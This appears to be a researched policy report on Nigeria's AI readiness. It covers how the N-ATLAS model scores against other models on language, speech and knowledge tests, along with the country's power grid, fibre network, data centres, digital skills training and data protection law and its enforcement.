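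The translation results are better evidence, because a model can't translate into Hausa just by following instructions well. Ajayi scored the output from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped with a human translation. N-ATLAS scored 49.6 translating into Hausa, 40.6 into Igbo and 27.2 into Yoruba, each roughly double Llama's score. It did much worse on general knowledge, scoring about 34 percent in each Nigerian language on a test where guessing would again give 25 percent.

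Ajayi's sample answers include a maths problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Llama 3 didn't understand the Yoruba version and commented "whatever that means" on some of the words. N-ATLAS answered in Yoruba and got the right total, 540 metres, but in Igbo it wrongly assumed that James ran every day.

In Hausa, N-ATLAS answered 180 metres, which Ajayi counts as an error. But the Hausa question, as Ajayi prints it, leaves out the three sprints and has James running 60 metres three times a week. For that question 180 is correct, so a bad translation of a test question can make a model look worse than it is.

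In another sample, N-ATLAS translated a Yoruba sentence about sending emails and getting very friendly replies as "they confirmed that I am not registered". This is plainly wrong, though Ajayi thinks it captures the core meaning. Such a mistake could do harm in a clinic or government office, since a reader who knows no Yoruba would have no reason to doubt such a fluent sentence.

### How does it compare with newer models?

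Ajayi compared N-ATLAS only with Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Afolabi and colleagues compared it with much larger and newer models. The table shows the percentage of their 100 questions about Nigeria that each model answered correctly.

| Model | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
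| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLAS | 15 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

The three American models with the highest scores got about two to five times as many answers right in Nigerian languages as N-ATLAS did. They scored only a little lower in those languages than in English, and GPT-5.6 did slightly better in Igbo than in English.

N-ATLAS did better against Kimi, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, which developers can download and run themselves. It averaged 8.7 percent across Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, compared with 9.0 for Kimi, 7.0 for Qwen3 and 3.7 for Mistral. Qwen3 is about 30 times as large as N-ATLAS, and Mistral more than 80 times. With only 100 questions, a gap of a few points could be chance, but N-ATLAS's result is still impressive for such a small model.

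The test also puts N-ATLAS at a disadvantage, because most of the questions ask for numbers from a single health survey, and training a model to write good Yoruba doesn't give it facts such as Nigeria's fertility rate. The results don't show which model translates best or gives farmers the clearest advice. Amazon sells access to the large models that its researchers tested, although nothing in the scores suggests that this affected the results.

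### Can N-ATLAS understand speech?

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A rate of 40 percent means about two mistakes for every five words spoken. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the program adds a lot of words.

*ÒWE-Voice* (Abolade, 2026) tested N-ATLAS's Yoruba speech model on 1,250 proverbs that volunteers read aloud in a quiet studio. Its word error rate was 72 percent. Meta's MMS model, which covers more than 1,100 languages, did worse, at 95 percent. Proverbs contain rare words and unusual phrasing, so N-ATLAS would probably do better with everyday sentences.

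Tone is one of the difficulties because Yoruba speakers distinguish some words only by pitch, such as *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ́* (hoe) and *ọkọ̀* (vehicle). On the proverbs, N-ATLAS had a tone error rate of 28 percent, compared with 67 percent for MMS.

Ogun, a member of Masakhane like Abolade, trained a free speech-recognition model for Nigerian languages and tested it on recordings of people reading ordinary sentences. Its error rates were 24 percent for Hausa, 34 percent for Igbo and 40 percent for Yoruba. The rates for MMS were 26, 45 and 54 percent. Whisper Large, a bigger version of the model that Awarri adapted, had error rates above 100 percent in all three languages.

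Ogun didn't test N-ATLAS. If N-ATLAS beat MMS by the same proportion on ordinary Yoruba sentences as it did on proverbs, its error rate would be about 41 percent, nearly as low as that of Ogun's model. This is only a guess, because it combines results from two different tests.

Real conversations are harder to transcribe than sentences read from a page. Ogun notes that Nigerians often say dates and measurements in English even when speaking another language, and NCAIR warns that its Hausa and Igbo models do worse when speakers mix in English. Other models have the same problem. *WaxalNet* found, for example, that MMS deletes English words from Yoruba speech or turns them into gibberish.

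*WaxalNet* (2026) reports a different kind of mistake in Whisper, which may replace Yoruba slang it doesn't recognise with a similar-sounding English word, changing the meaning of the sentence. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) finds that Yoruba is among the languages where accuracy falls most between read and spontaneous speech. A trader asking about fertiliser prices in a noisy market, half in Yoruba and half in English, would be a severe test for any of these models.

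### Licence and use

Anyone who accepts the conditions can download N-ATLAS for free, but the licence limits free use to organisations and projects with no more than 1,000 active users in any 30 days. Larger ones need a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. Tijani describes N-ATLAS as open source, though by the usual definition an open-source licence has no such limit.

The free licence would have covered the 657 pupils in the Benin City chatbot programme, but not a programme twice that size. The cap applies just when a successful pilot starts to spread, the stage the government set up the Scaling Hub to support. The ministry is a party to the licence, so it could presumably lift the cap for schools and clinics.

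There is little public evidence that many people use N-ATLAS. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, showed 259 downloads of the text model in a month around August 2026, and 589 of the Hausa speech model in a month around June.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company could download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. Hugging Face also listed 18 small web apps that used the text model. Ajayi built one that lets visitors chat with N-ATLAS and compare its translations with Llama's, but warns that it may sometimes be offline because of the cost. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered N-ATLAS ready to run. These figures suggest that developers are experimenting with N-ATLAS, but they don't show that it has become part of daily life in Nigeria.

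### What have the countries in ATLAS Umoja agreed?

*Umoja* is Swahili for unity. Tijani launched the initiative in Abuja on 23 July 2026, at the African Telecommunications Union's Conference of Plenipotentiaries, where member states meet every four years to set the union's priorities. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy's *ATU Plenipotentiary Conference Kicks Off in Abuja* (2026) calls the initiative the ATLAS Network and reports that Nigeria invited the union's 52 member states to join.

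The next day, the GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile phone operators, announced it as ATLAS Umoja AI. Its backers are the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, along with the GSMA, Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. They plan to share expertise, datasets and good practice, and to attract investment in AI for African languages.

In its announcement, the GSMA gave no funding amount, timetable or list of languages, and didn't say who would own the shared data. It's also unclear who is in charge. TelecomTV's *The African Telecoms Union announced the Abuja Ministerial Declaration* describes the initiative as led by the GSMA, while the ministry presents it as Tijani's. Ministers at the conference also adopted a declaration, but its commitments are mainly about internet access and digital services.

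Cooperation could still be useful, especially between neighbours. People in parts of Benin and Togo speak Yoruba, so recordings from Nigeria or either of these countries could improve speech recognition in all three. Kenya and Namibia would gain less from Nigerian data, but could learn from how Awarri collected and checked it.

Other groups have shown more progress so far. According to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026), by August 2026 the LINGUA Africa programme had selected 26 projects that cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. In October, the South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, a small model it trained from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026).

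### Does Nigeria need its own model?

Tijani argues for N-ATLAS and ATLAS Umoja partly on grounds of sovereignty. At the launch of ATLAS Umoja, he said Africa must build the benefits of AI on "our own languages, cultures and knowledge systems". Angela Wamola, the GSMA's head of Africa, argued that many people stay offline because they lack digital skills or find little online that is relevant to them, and she expects AI in everyday languages to help with both.

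TechAfrica News reported that the mobile operator MTN has also promised to support the collection of African language data. MTN and the GSMA's other members would profit if more Africans went online, and Awarri's founder, Silas Adekunle, who also backs ATLAS Umoja, has an obvious interest in it, though their arguments may still be right.

Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest another reason to have a national model. If American companies raised their prices or left the market, Nigeria would have to rely on models it can run itself, and the large ones in the test were poor at Nigerian languages. N-ATLAS is also small enough that Afolabi and colleagues ran it on a single graphics card, so a hospital could use it without a good internet connection and without sending patients' details abroad.

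The case against a national model comes more from test results than from people who openly oppose one. Afolabi and colleagues don't object to N-ATLAS, but they conclude that Africans need AI trained on authoritative African data, "not only models adapted to African languages". They also expect that letting a model look up official tables would help more than further training on general text.

General models are also improving quickly. Gooey.AI, a company that tests AI on spoken questions with support from the Gates Foundation, reports in *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* that general models still needed machine translation to handle Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda in the third quarter of 2025. The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations could often understand text in these languages directly.

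Gooey.AI's 2026 tests scored answers to health questions by how closely they matched an expert's. The best scores were 0.71 out of 1 for Hausa and 0.55 for Igbo. The published results don't include N-ATLAS. General models also score too low for anyone to rely on their answers without a health worker.

Awarri will find it hard to keep up. In August 2026, its text model was still version 1.0, released in September 2025 and built on a 2024 base model. The company plans to add more languages, longer conversations and training based on people's judgements of the model's answers, but gives no dates or budget.

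Nigeria could get more for its money by paying for data and speech recognition instead of trying to match general models. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to record Igbo speakers in villages or correct Yoruba translations, and good recordings stay useful after a model goes out of date. Gooey.AI's best result for Igbo came from combining a general language model with a separate speech recogniser, which suggests that this division of labour can work.

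That would require other developers to have access to the data. In October 2025, a month after the release of N-ATLAS, NCAIR had no public datasets on its Hugging Face page. Researchers could download the models there, but not the recordings and corrected translations that Awarri used to train them.

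## Does Nigeria have the electricity, networks, computing and skills that AI needs?

Nigeria has enough electricity, networks, computing and skills for millions of people to use a chatbot on a phone, but not for the widespread, dependable use of AI that the high-adoption scenario assumes. The national grid supplies about 4,000 megawatts to 230 million people, and twice in autumn 2026 it lost around four-fifths of that supply within hours. Work on a national fibre network started only around the start of December 2026. The government has trained less than 5 percent of the three million people it wants to train in digital skills. Data centres are harder to judge because the published totals include planned buildings as well as finished ones.

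### Electricity

Esiedesa (2026) reported in *Power supply crashes to 781MW as four lines trip* that Nigeria's power stations were supplying 3,990 megawatts (MW) at midnight on 20 November. That is about 17 watts per person, enough to light one or two LED bulbs each, with nothing left for factories. Shortly after noon, four transmission lines shut off automatically within 16 minutes, and by 1pm supply was down to 781 MW. Engineers had all four lines working again before 3pm, but at 5pm the grid was supplying only 2,568 MW.

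A month earlier, on 19 October, supply had fallen from 3,647 MW to 675 MW within an hour as nine of 21 power stations went offline, allAfrica reported. In early November, parts of Lagos, Abuja and three other states had several days of reduced supply. The Nigerian Independent System Operator, which runs the grid, blamed a gas shortage and low output from hydroelectric dams, according to allAfrica.

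The government stressed that the early November outages did not come from a major grid failure, and the operator said on 20 November that the grid had not collapsed. Engineers find it much harder to restart a collapsed grid than to reconnect a few lines, but shops and clinics lose power in both cases.

The power ministry also said that supply in the affected areas had noticeably improved before the November outages. The outages had different causes, including the loss of four transmission lines and a shortage of gas, so neither more power stations nor better lines alone would have prevented them all. The Electricity Act of 2023 lets states license and regulate their own power suppliers, so a state such as Lagos could eventually depend less on the national grid.

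Outages affect some uses of AI much more than others. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sick goat needs a charged phone and a working mobile tower, while the AI probably runs in another country. A small solar panel can charge the phone. Off-grid solar systems provided 55 percent of new electricity connections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2020 and 2022, according to Schindler and colleagues. An office that uses AI for its accounts needs computers and an internet connection throughout the working day, which takes more power than a household-sized solar panel can supply.

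The economists report that 78 percent of firms in the region have routine outages, and outages cost firms an average of 8.4 percent of annual sales, compared with 5.2 percent worldwide. That loss is large next to the 4 percent that AI might add to GDP over a decade, although sales and GDP are not directly comparable. Reliable electricity would probably be worth more to many firms than AI.

In Nigeria, 86 percent of firms own or share a generator, compared with 65 percent in Kenya and 63 percent in South Africa, the other two main data-centre countries.

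Generators are especially expensive for a data centre because it runs day and night. A hypothetical data centre that draws a steady 10 MW uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. If grid power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and generator power costs 30 cents, the annual bill is $8.8 million when the grid supplies all the electricity. If generators supply 30 percent of it, the average price rises to 16 cents and the bill to $14 million.

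The owner also has to buy enough generators to supply the full 10 MW, even if they stand idle most of the time, and batteries to cover the seconds before the generators start. A data centre in a country with a reliable grid needs backup too, but burns far less fuel.

### Phones, broadband and the price of data

Estimates of internet use in Nigeria vary widely. *Nigeria Sovereign Fibre* (2026), a loan document from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), gives a figure of 163 million internet users, or about 71 percent of the population. But it also lists 154 million mobile subscribers and 3.7 million fixed broadband subscribers, a total of less than 163 million. The 163 million figure therefore probably includes some people twice, perhaps because they have two SIM cards.

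The bank also reports that 52 percent of men and 33 percent of women use mobile internet, an average of just over 42 percent, which is probably closer to the truth. That would put Nigeria slightly above Schindler and colleagues' 2024 average for Africa of 38 percent, and far below the world average of 68 percent.

The share of Nigerians who use AI cannot exceed the share who are online. The high-adoption scenario requires about 40 percent adoption, so if 42 percent of Nigerians are online, nearly all of them would have to use AI. Reaching 40 percent is much more plausible if more people come online first.

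Most Nigerians who are offline seem to live within reach of a network. More than half of the population doesn't use mobile internet, but the EBRD puts the number of unconnected Nigerians at more than 33 million (about 14 percent), and Tijani says that more than 20 million (about 9 percent) live in communities without any telecommunications service. Many people who have coverage but are offline presumably lack a suitable phone, the money for data or the skills to go online. For example, only 32 percent of women own a smartphone, although 88 percent own a mobile phone.

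The government plans about 3,700 new towers for areas without coverage, or one for every 5,400 people Tijani wants to reach. He expected work to begin around October 2026, allAfrica reported in August. The towers could make a big difference in those areas, but they won't help people in cities such as Ibadan who can't afford a smartphone.

Nigeria ranks 109th in the world for internet affordability, according to the EBRD. The government recently lifted a decade-old cap on mobile tariffs. Higher prices may push some users offline, but they also give operators more money for new towers. In return for lifting the cap, the government requires better service and wider coverage.

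The price of data matters less for text than for video. A 300-word answer from a chatbot is about 2 kilobytes of text. Even if the app uses 50 times as much data for everything else, one gigabyte is enough for about 10,000 answers. An hour of video lessons can use half a gigabyte. For a farmer who only wants written advice, the phone probably costs more than the data.

Offices and schools benefit more from fixed broadband, which is usually faster and more reliable than a mobile connection. In late 2024, fixed broadband reached 8.4 percent of Nigeria, probably measured by household, nearly 25 percentage points less than in Senegal. Even this figure makes access look better than it is, because about 95 percent of Nigeria's "fixed" connections use radio signals from the mobile network. At most about 185,000 subscribers can have a cable.

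### The 90,000-kilometre fibre network

Fibre-optic cable reaches only 490 of Nigeria's 774 local government areas. The government's main plan to extend it is Project BRIDGE, which is supposed to lay another 90,000 kilometres. This would lengthen the national backbone, the long-distance part of the network, from 35,000 to 125,000 kilometres.

A new company will own the cables and rent capacity to internet providers on equal terms, and the providers will build the last stretch to homes and offices. MTN, the largest mobile operator, has 82 percent of fixed broadband subscriptions, and the EBRD reports that big companies have an advantage because they own more of the backbone. If smaller rivals can rent the same capacity, competition might bring prices down. But the new company could also become too powerful, since the EBRD expects it to connect about 75 percent of public facilities.

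The World Bank (2025) approved a $500 million loan for Project BRIDGE, Nigeria's fibre network expansion, in October 2025 and put the project's total cost at $1.6 billion. The network is to connect 38,800 public schools, 16,900 health facilities and 3,400 local government offices. The African Development Bank has since approved $200 million (Okeke, 2026, *Nigeria Secures $200M Loan to Quadruple Fibre Network Under Project BRIDGE*), and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has approved $100 million. Obiechina (2026), in *Nigeria, EU, Euro Bank Sign €14m Grant Agreement on Fibre-Optic Infrastructure*, also reported a €14 million grant agreement with the European Union in October.

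These loans total $800 million, so private investors would have to provide about another $800 million, or about $1.2 billion if the more recent press figure of $2 billion for the whole project is right. Private investors must also own at least 51 percent of the company. The EBRD concluded that private money alone would not fund the network because the risks were too high and the expected returns negative. The public loans should make the investment more attractive, but the private money was not yet secure in August 2026. When Tijani announced the new company, Bridge Open Access, that month, he listed bringing in strategic investors among the remaining tasks, according to Developing Telecoms.

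The start date has slipped several times. TechCabal's *Nigeria takes 49% stake in World Bank-backed $2bn fibre project* reported that the first 30,000 kilometres would start rolling out in early 2026. In August, Tijani told reporters that crews would start laying fibre "in a few weeks' time", and ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria to begin 90000km fibre optic network project in October* later gave the start as October. On 4 December, Tanner's *Nigeria starts work on Project BRIDGE fibre network* reported a groundbreaking ceremony in Katsina, in the north-west.

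Tijani said in September that the work would take three years instead of five, according to Onukwue (2026), in *Nigeria set to complete $2B fiber optic rollout in 3 years*. To meet that schedule, crews would have to lay about 82 kilometres of fibre a day, or 30,000 kilometres a year, which is almost as much as the whole existing backbone.

The lenders seem to expect slower progress. TechCabal's *World Bank ties Nigeria’s Project BRIDGE $500m loan to strict milestones* reports that the World Bank will pay out its loan between 2026 and 2031. The payments depend on results, as TechCabal's *Nigeria lands $126m European backing for national fibre project* (2026) explains:

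- $6 million in 2026 to set up the company;
- $155 million in 2027, once the company is fully operating and has completed 5,000 kilometres;
- the rest in stages, including when the network reaches 25,000 and 65,000 kilometres.

The company must build each stretch of cable before it receives the next payment, which protects the World Bank from paying for cables that are never laid. But the company needs other money to build each stretch, so delays in finding investors could quickly delay construction.

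The EBRD rates the likelihood of implementation problems as high. It cites limited capacity among those carrying out the project, a shortage of local technical expertise, and the 2027 election, which could slow decisions. State governments also charge different fees for permission to dig along roads. Nigeria's government has moved its target date for 70 percent broadband penetration from 2025 to 2031.

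Nigeria has tried to build open-access networks before and failed. The new project may go better because it has more public money and its lenders will check completed cable before they pay. But construction is just beginning, so the project can't have improved anyone's connection yet.

### Data centres and AI chips

Nigeria has 25 data centres, compared with 62 in South Africa and 19 in Kenya. These counts are uncertain. Schindler and colleagues write that Africa has about 160 data centres, but the figures in their chart add up to 213 for sub-Saharan Africa alone. They took the two figures from different sources, which may define a data centre differently.

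The number of sites is also a poor measure of computing power. The economists put Africa's 160 sites at 5.5 percent of the world's total, but sub-Saharan Africa's 0.4 gigawatts (400 MW) of capacity is less than 1 percent of the world's. Spread over 213 sites, that is an average of less than 2 MW each. At that average, Nigeria's 25 sites would have about 47 MW in total, less than half the planned size of a single new campus in Lagos.

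Even data-centre capacity in megawatts doesn't measure how much AI a country can run, because the region's data centres mainly serve telecoms companies and general cloud services such as file storage. Running large AI models takes specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which need more electricity and cooling than ordinary servers. Owners can add GPUs to an existing building only if its power supply and cooling can support them.

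The largest known plan is a $700 million deal between Cassava Technologies and NVIDIA for 12,000 GPUs in Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The IMF economists don't give each country's share, but an equal split would give Nigeria 2,400. That would be plenty for small models such as N-ATLAS, which can run on a single GPU, but far too few to compete with the companies that train the most capable models.

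This deal suggests that expensive electricity adds little to the cost of running GPUs. The price comes to about $58,000 per GPU, possibly including other equipment, or $1.33 an hour over an assumed life of five years. If each GPU and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the electricity costs 15 cents an hour at the invented grid price above, or 24 cents if generators supply 30 percent of it. Using the generators therefore raises the total hourly cost by only about 6 percent, from $1.48 to $1.57.

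So an AI data centre could be viable at Nigeria's electricity prices. Power cuts could do more damage than the prices, because the owner still bears the $1.33 while the chips stand idle. An outage can also interrupt a model's training, and engineers then have to restart from the last saved version.

Nigerians can use ChatGPT without local data centres, but local computing can shorten delays, keep sensitive data in the country and let customers pay in naira. Kachifu Abdullahi, who heads Nigeria's information technology agency, argues that control over AI must include the data centres as well as the models, according to THISDAY's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026). That control would still be incomplete because Nigeria would depend on foreign chips.

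### How much of the $1.85 billion is real?

An allAfrica article describes the $1.85 billion in NCAIR's progress report as "AI infrastructure commitments", although part of it is venture capital, which start-ups can spend on salaries or advertising.

The table shows how far the main projects had got, according to NCAIR's April 2026 report. It also includes the Cassava deal and a target from Nigeria's new cloud policy that THISDAY reported in August.

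| Project | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| MTN Nigeria data centre | $235 million | first phase complete |
| Kasi Cloud campus, Lagos | $250 million | has investment and a launch, but no figure for capacity in use |
| Equinix data centre, Lagos | $22 million | plans announced in November 2025 |
| BCN and Zadara AI cloud | not stated | partnership to launch a service |
| Cassava and NVIDIA GPUs | $700 million in five countries | deal agreed, Nigeria's share not stated |
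| National Digital Cloud Policy | $750 million | government target for private investment over 24 months |

MTN's first phase is the only entry that is clearly complete. Kasi Cloud has funding and plans 100 MW, but a campus's capacity on completion can be many times its capacity at opening. The $750 million is hoped-for investment, so it does not belong with the commitments.

About $1.1 billion of the data-centre total is not matched to a named project and price. Some of it may well be real, since companies don't always publish what they spend. But the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *#WeekInReview* (2026) describes the report as an "ecosystem-led compilation", which is much weaker evidence than audited accounts. It is safer to say that companies have announced up to $1.6 billion for data centres and have finished part of one large project.

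### Could data centres pay for new power supply?

A 100 MW campus running at full power would use about 2.5 percent of what the Nigerian grid supplied at midnight on 20 November, and 13 percent of the supply that remained at 1pm. Schindler and colleagues argue that data centres could help to expand the grid, even though such a large load might seem bad for its other users.

A developer borrows most of the money for a power station and repays it from electricity sales over many years. Lenders hesitate if the customers are thousands of scattered households that use little electricity and may not pay their bills. A data centre uses a large, predictable amount day and night, and can sign a contract for many years. The economists argue that this contract lets the developer get a loan for a power station and the lines to reach the data centre, which other customers nearby can use too. They call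 a customer like the data centre an anchor tenant.

Kenya is the paper's main example. It generates more than 90 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, and the planned Microsoft and G42 campus at Naivasha would draw its power directly from geothermal energy, which is heat from underground.

The economists also acknowledge that a data centre may take electricity from existing customers. Suppose the grid supplies 4,000 MW and a new data centre uses 100 MW. Other customers lose 100 MW if the data centre buys from existing power stations, but gain 50 MW if it pays for a new 150 MW station. Where the government subsidises electricity, extra demand can also cost taxpayers money. Nigeria's electricity subsidies were about 0.2 percent of GDP in 2022.

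Schindler and colleagues say the outcome depends on the terms of the power contracts and on whether the government requires companies to extend the grid. Nigeria's recent outages suggest that it also depends on gas supply and transmission. A new gas-fired station adds little power if it competes with existing stations for scarce gas, so the developer would have to secure new gas or use another energy source. New stations help other customers only if the transmission lines can carry the extra power. A campus with its own power station might avoid the grid's problems without fixing them.

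The economists' estimate of future demand looks much too high. They assume that sub-Saharan Africa will have 0.5 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2035, which they call a moderate expansion, and calculate that this would require about 14 gigawatts, 35 times the region's present data-centre capacity. That implies 2,800 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide, about 20 times the capacity of all power stations in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. The estimate is this high because they assume that today's exponential growth will continue. The argument about anchor tenants doesn't depend on this estimate, and for Nigeria even a few hundred megawatts would matter.

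### Three million technical talents

Most people who use AI at work only need to be comfortable with a computer or phone, ask clear questions and notice when an answer is wrong. A smaller group has to connect AI to company systems, and a much smaller one develops new models. Nigeria is short of people at all three levels.

The EBRD cites a 2022 World Bank assessment in which 68 percent of participants had moderate smartphone skills, but only 39 percent were proficient with laptops or tablets and 31 percent with desktop computers. This lack of computer skills is a particular problem for office work, where AI is likely to save the most time.

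The numbers for 3MTT, the government's largest training programme, shrink quickly at each step from registration to work.

| Stage | People | Share of the three-million target |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1.87 million | 62% |
| Trained | 125,000–135,000 | 4–5% |
| Linked to job opportunities | 15,000 | 0.5% |
| In paid internships | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The registration figure comes from a speech given in August 2026 on behalf of George Akume, a senior government official. The speech gave the number of people trained as more than 125,000, but NCAIR had already reported more than 135,000 in April, so the speech probably used an older figure.

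NCAIR writes that 3MTT is on course to train three million people because another 1.8 million are waiting. Training all of them would bring the total to only about 1.9 million. The pace is the bigger problem. The programme trained about 56,000 people a year from its start in late 2023 to April 2026, and at that rate it would take more than 50 years to reach three million. Online courses could speed it up a great deal, but people are more likely to drop out of them.

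It's hard to tell how many graduates have found work, because "linked to job opportunities" could mean that they got jobs or only that they were introduced to employers. One source NCAIR lists in this part of its report is a newspaper article whose web address says that the government "eyes" 15,000 jobs, so the number may have begun as a target. The paid internships are a more concrete result, but only about one in 45 of the people trained got one.

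These are the government's own counts, and they don't show how many graduates would have found work without 3MTT. The programme has had about 14 registrations for every person trained, so it could easily fill some places by lottery. Researchers outside the ministry could then compare the winners' later jobs and pay with those of applicants who weren't selected.

Funding could also limit the programme. The European Union has set aside €5 million for 3MTT, which is less than €2 for each of the nearly 2.9 million people still to train. Company contributions include ₦1 billion (about $700,000 at the EBRD's exchange rate) from the mobile operator Airtel. Separately, Microsoft and the government plan to train four million Nigerians in AI and other technology skills over five years. The two targets total seven million people, but many could take both kinds of course.

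### Why AI specialists leave

Training specialists helps Nigerian employers only if enough of them stay or work for Nigerian companies from abroad. Schindler and colleagues describe emigration as a problem for the whole continent but give no figure for Nigeria. They attribute it partly to a shortage of computing power. According to United Nations figures they cite, only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the powerful computers their research requires.

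This slows down model development, which involves changing a model, training it again and checking whether it has improved. A specialist in a rich country may get a result every 30 minutes, while one in Africa may wait up to six days. In that time, the first specialist could in principle try 288 versions, which gives ambitious researchers in Africa an obvious reason to move to a richer country.

New data centres in Nigeria would leave many specialists no better off unless the centres charge less than foreign providers or the government pays for researchers' time on them. Researchers can already rent GPUs in other countries over the internet, so their problem is often money. The government's earlier research scheme offered up to ₦5 million per project, or about $3,500 at the EBRD's exchange rate. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would rent one GPU for about ten weeks, with nothing left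 for salaries or data.

Higher pay abroad would still give people a reason to leave even if computing were free. Successful training could therefore increase emigration at first, because better skills bring better offers. Nigeria would still benefit in some ways, since emigrants send money home and some return or help from a distance, as members of the diaspora did with the national AI strategy. But a Nigerian engineer who works full-time for a company in London is little help to a hospital in Kano that needs someone to install and maintain an AI system.

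## Which laws govern AI in Nigeria, and are they enforced?

Nigeria has no general law on AI. The National AI Strategy sets out the government's goals, but companies are not legally required to follow it. The main binding rules are in the Data Protection Act 2023, which covers AI only when it uses information about identifiable people. A bill before the National Assembly would go much further, but it appears not to have become law by early December 2026.

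The Nigeria Data Protection Commission has enforced the 2023 Act more assertively since 2024 and has fined well-known companies. But it reports that many lenders ignore the rule on automated decisions, which is the most important part of the Act for AI.

### What the Data Protection Act requires

If a trader in Kaduna applies for a loan through an app and software rejects her, she can use the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* to ask the lender whether it uses automated decision-making and what the consequences are for her. Section 37 also gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a loan refusal probably does.

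A company can still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law allows it and provides safeguards, or if the person consents. Lenders could try to use these exceptions for almost every customer, since a loan is a contract and many people tick a consent box without reading the terms. But the same section requires companies to let people give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. These rights appear to apply even under the exceptions, so the trader could still insist that an employee look at her application.

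A lender could also argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated if an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software suggests. Section 37 doesn't specify how carefully the employee has to check.

The Act's limits on sending personal data abroad also apply to AI use, because most chatbots run in other countries. If a nurse types a patient's name and symptoms into one, the clinic has probably transferred personal data abroad. It then needs a legal basis, such as adequate protection where the data is received or the patient's informed consent.

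The commission can order people to answer questions, hand over records or make sworn statements. It can also open an investigation without a complaint, which matters because a borrower who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. People who do complain can sue at the same time, according to the law firm Templars' *Navigating the Enforcement Framework under the Data Protection Act 2023* (2023).

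In *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, Juma and Faturoti (2025) explain that Nigeria can fine organisations "of major importance" up to ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2 percent of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. A bank in this category with revenue of ₦50 billion could therefore be fined up to ₦1 billion. The paper puts the fine for other organisations at ₦2 million. Kenya's limit is KES 5 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower, so even the largest company there can't be fined more than KES 5 million.

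The Act does little about AI that causes harm without misusing personal data. For example, a farmer who loses a crop because a chatbot recommended the wrong fertiliser would have no obvious claim under it. Juma and Faturoti also warn that the Act's exemptions for national security and law enforcement could allow state surveillance.

A few older laws also apply to AI. The Copyright Act lets the Nigerian Copyright Commission demand access to databases without a warrant. Mondaq's *Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 (NDPA) Restrictions on Automated Data Processing* suggests the commission could use this power to check whether a company trained its AI on copyrighted work. The Cybercrime Act makes it a crime to break into computer systems for fraud, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

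### Where does the IMF's judgement come from?

Schindler and colleagues give no source for their footnote about Nigeria's "foundational organizational and enforcement issues". The claim probably comes from an article by Juma and Faturoti, two legal scholars at British universities. In its summary, they write that Kenya "has achieved measurable progress in data protection enforcement" while Nigeria is "still grappling with foundational issues". Like Schindler and colleagues, they also attribute weak enforcement in Africa to fragmented regulation and limited capacity.

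If the IMF's judgement came from Juma and Faturoti's article, it was already old when the IMF published it in July 2026. The article came out in May 2025, and most of its evidence on enforcement is from 2023. Juma and Faturoti also caution that both regulators were too new to assess comprehensively.

Juma and Faturoti criticize Nigeria mainly for how it set up its regulator. Kenya's parliament funds the Kenyan regulator directly, while Nigeria's commission depends partly on money from other regulators, which could give them influence over it. The head of the Nigerian commission also answers to a council. Kenya's regulator commits to resolving complaints within 90 days and has opened regional offices. The Nigerian commission must announce a decision within 45 days of meeting with the parties, but Juma and Faturoti found no deadline for holding that meeting.

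Two cases involving online lenders show the difference. In Kenya, six people complained within 40 days that Mulla Pride was bombarding them with calls and texts about other people's loans. The regulator combined the complaints, found the company liable and fined it KES 2,975,000. In Nigeria, a lender threatened to shame a borrower who had defaulted, then got into his phone and spread confidential information. When the commission called it to a meeting, the company denied being a lender and said the phone numbers were not its own. Juma and Faturoti report no penalty and note that detailed records of Nigerian cases are scarce.

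Nigeria's regulator, however, imposed more in fines than Kenya's. Kenya's imposed about $124,700 in 2023, although it issued more decisions than any other regulator in Africa. Nigeria's imposed more than ₦350 million, which is about $245,000 even at the weaker exchange rate of 2026. Kenya's progress was in handling complaints quickly and openly.

### How active is the regulator now?

Nigeria's commission has done much more since then. In July 2025 it fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766.2 million (about $540,000), partly for sending subscribers' data abroad without adequate safeguards, according to Nairametrics' *NDPC says Nigeria's data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion* (2026). BusinessDay reports that the commission fined Fidelity Bank ₦555.8 million a year earlier for using personal data without informed consent and for how its apps used cookies. Both fines far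 exceed ₦10 million, so the 2 percent rule has clearly led to larger penalties.

The MultiChoice fine is also a warning to companies that send customers' data to AI services abroad. But neither penalty, as reported, was about automated decisions.

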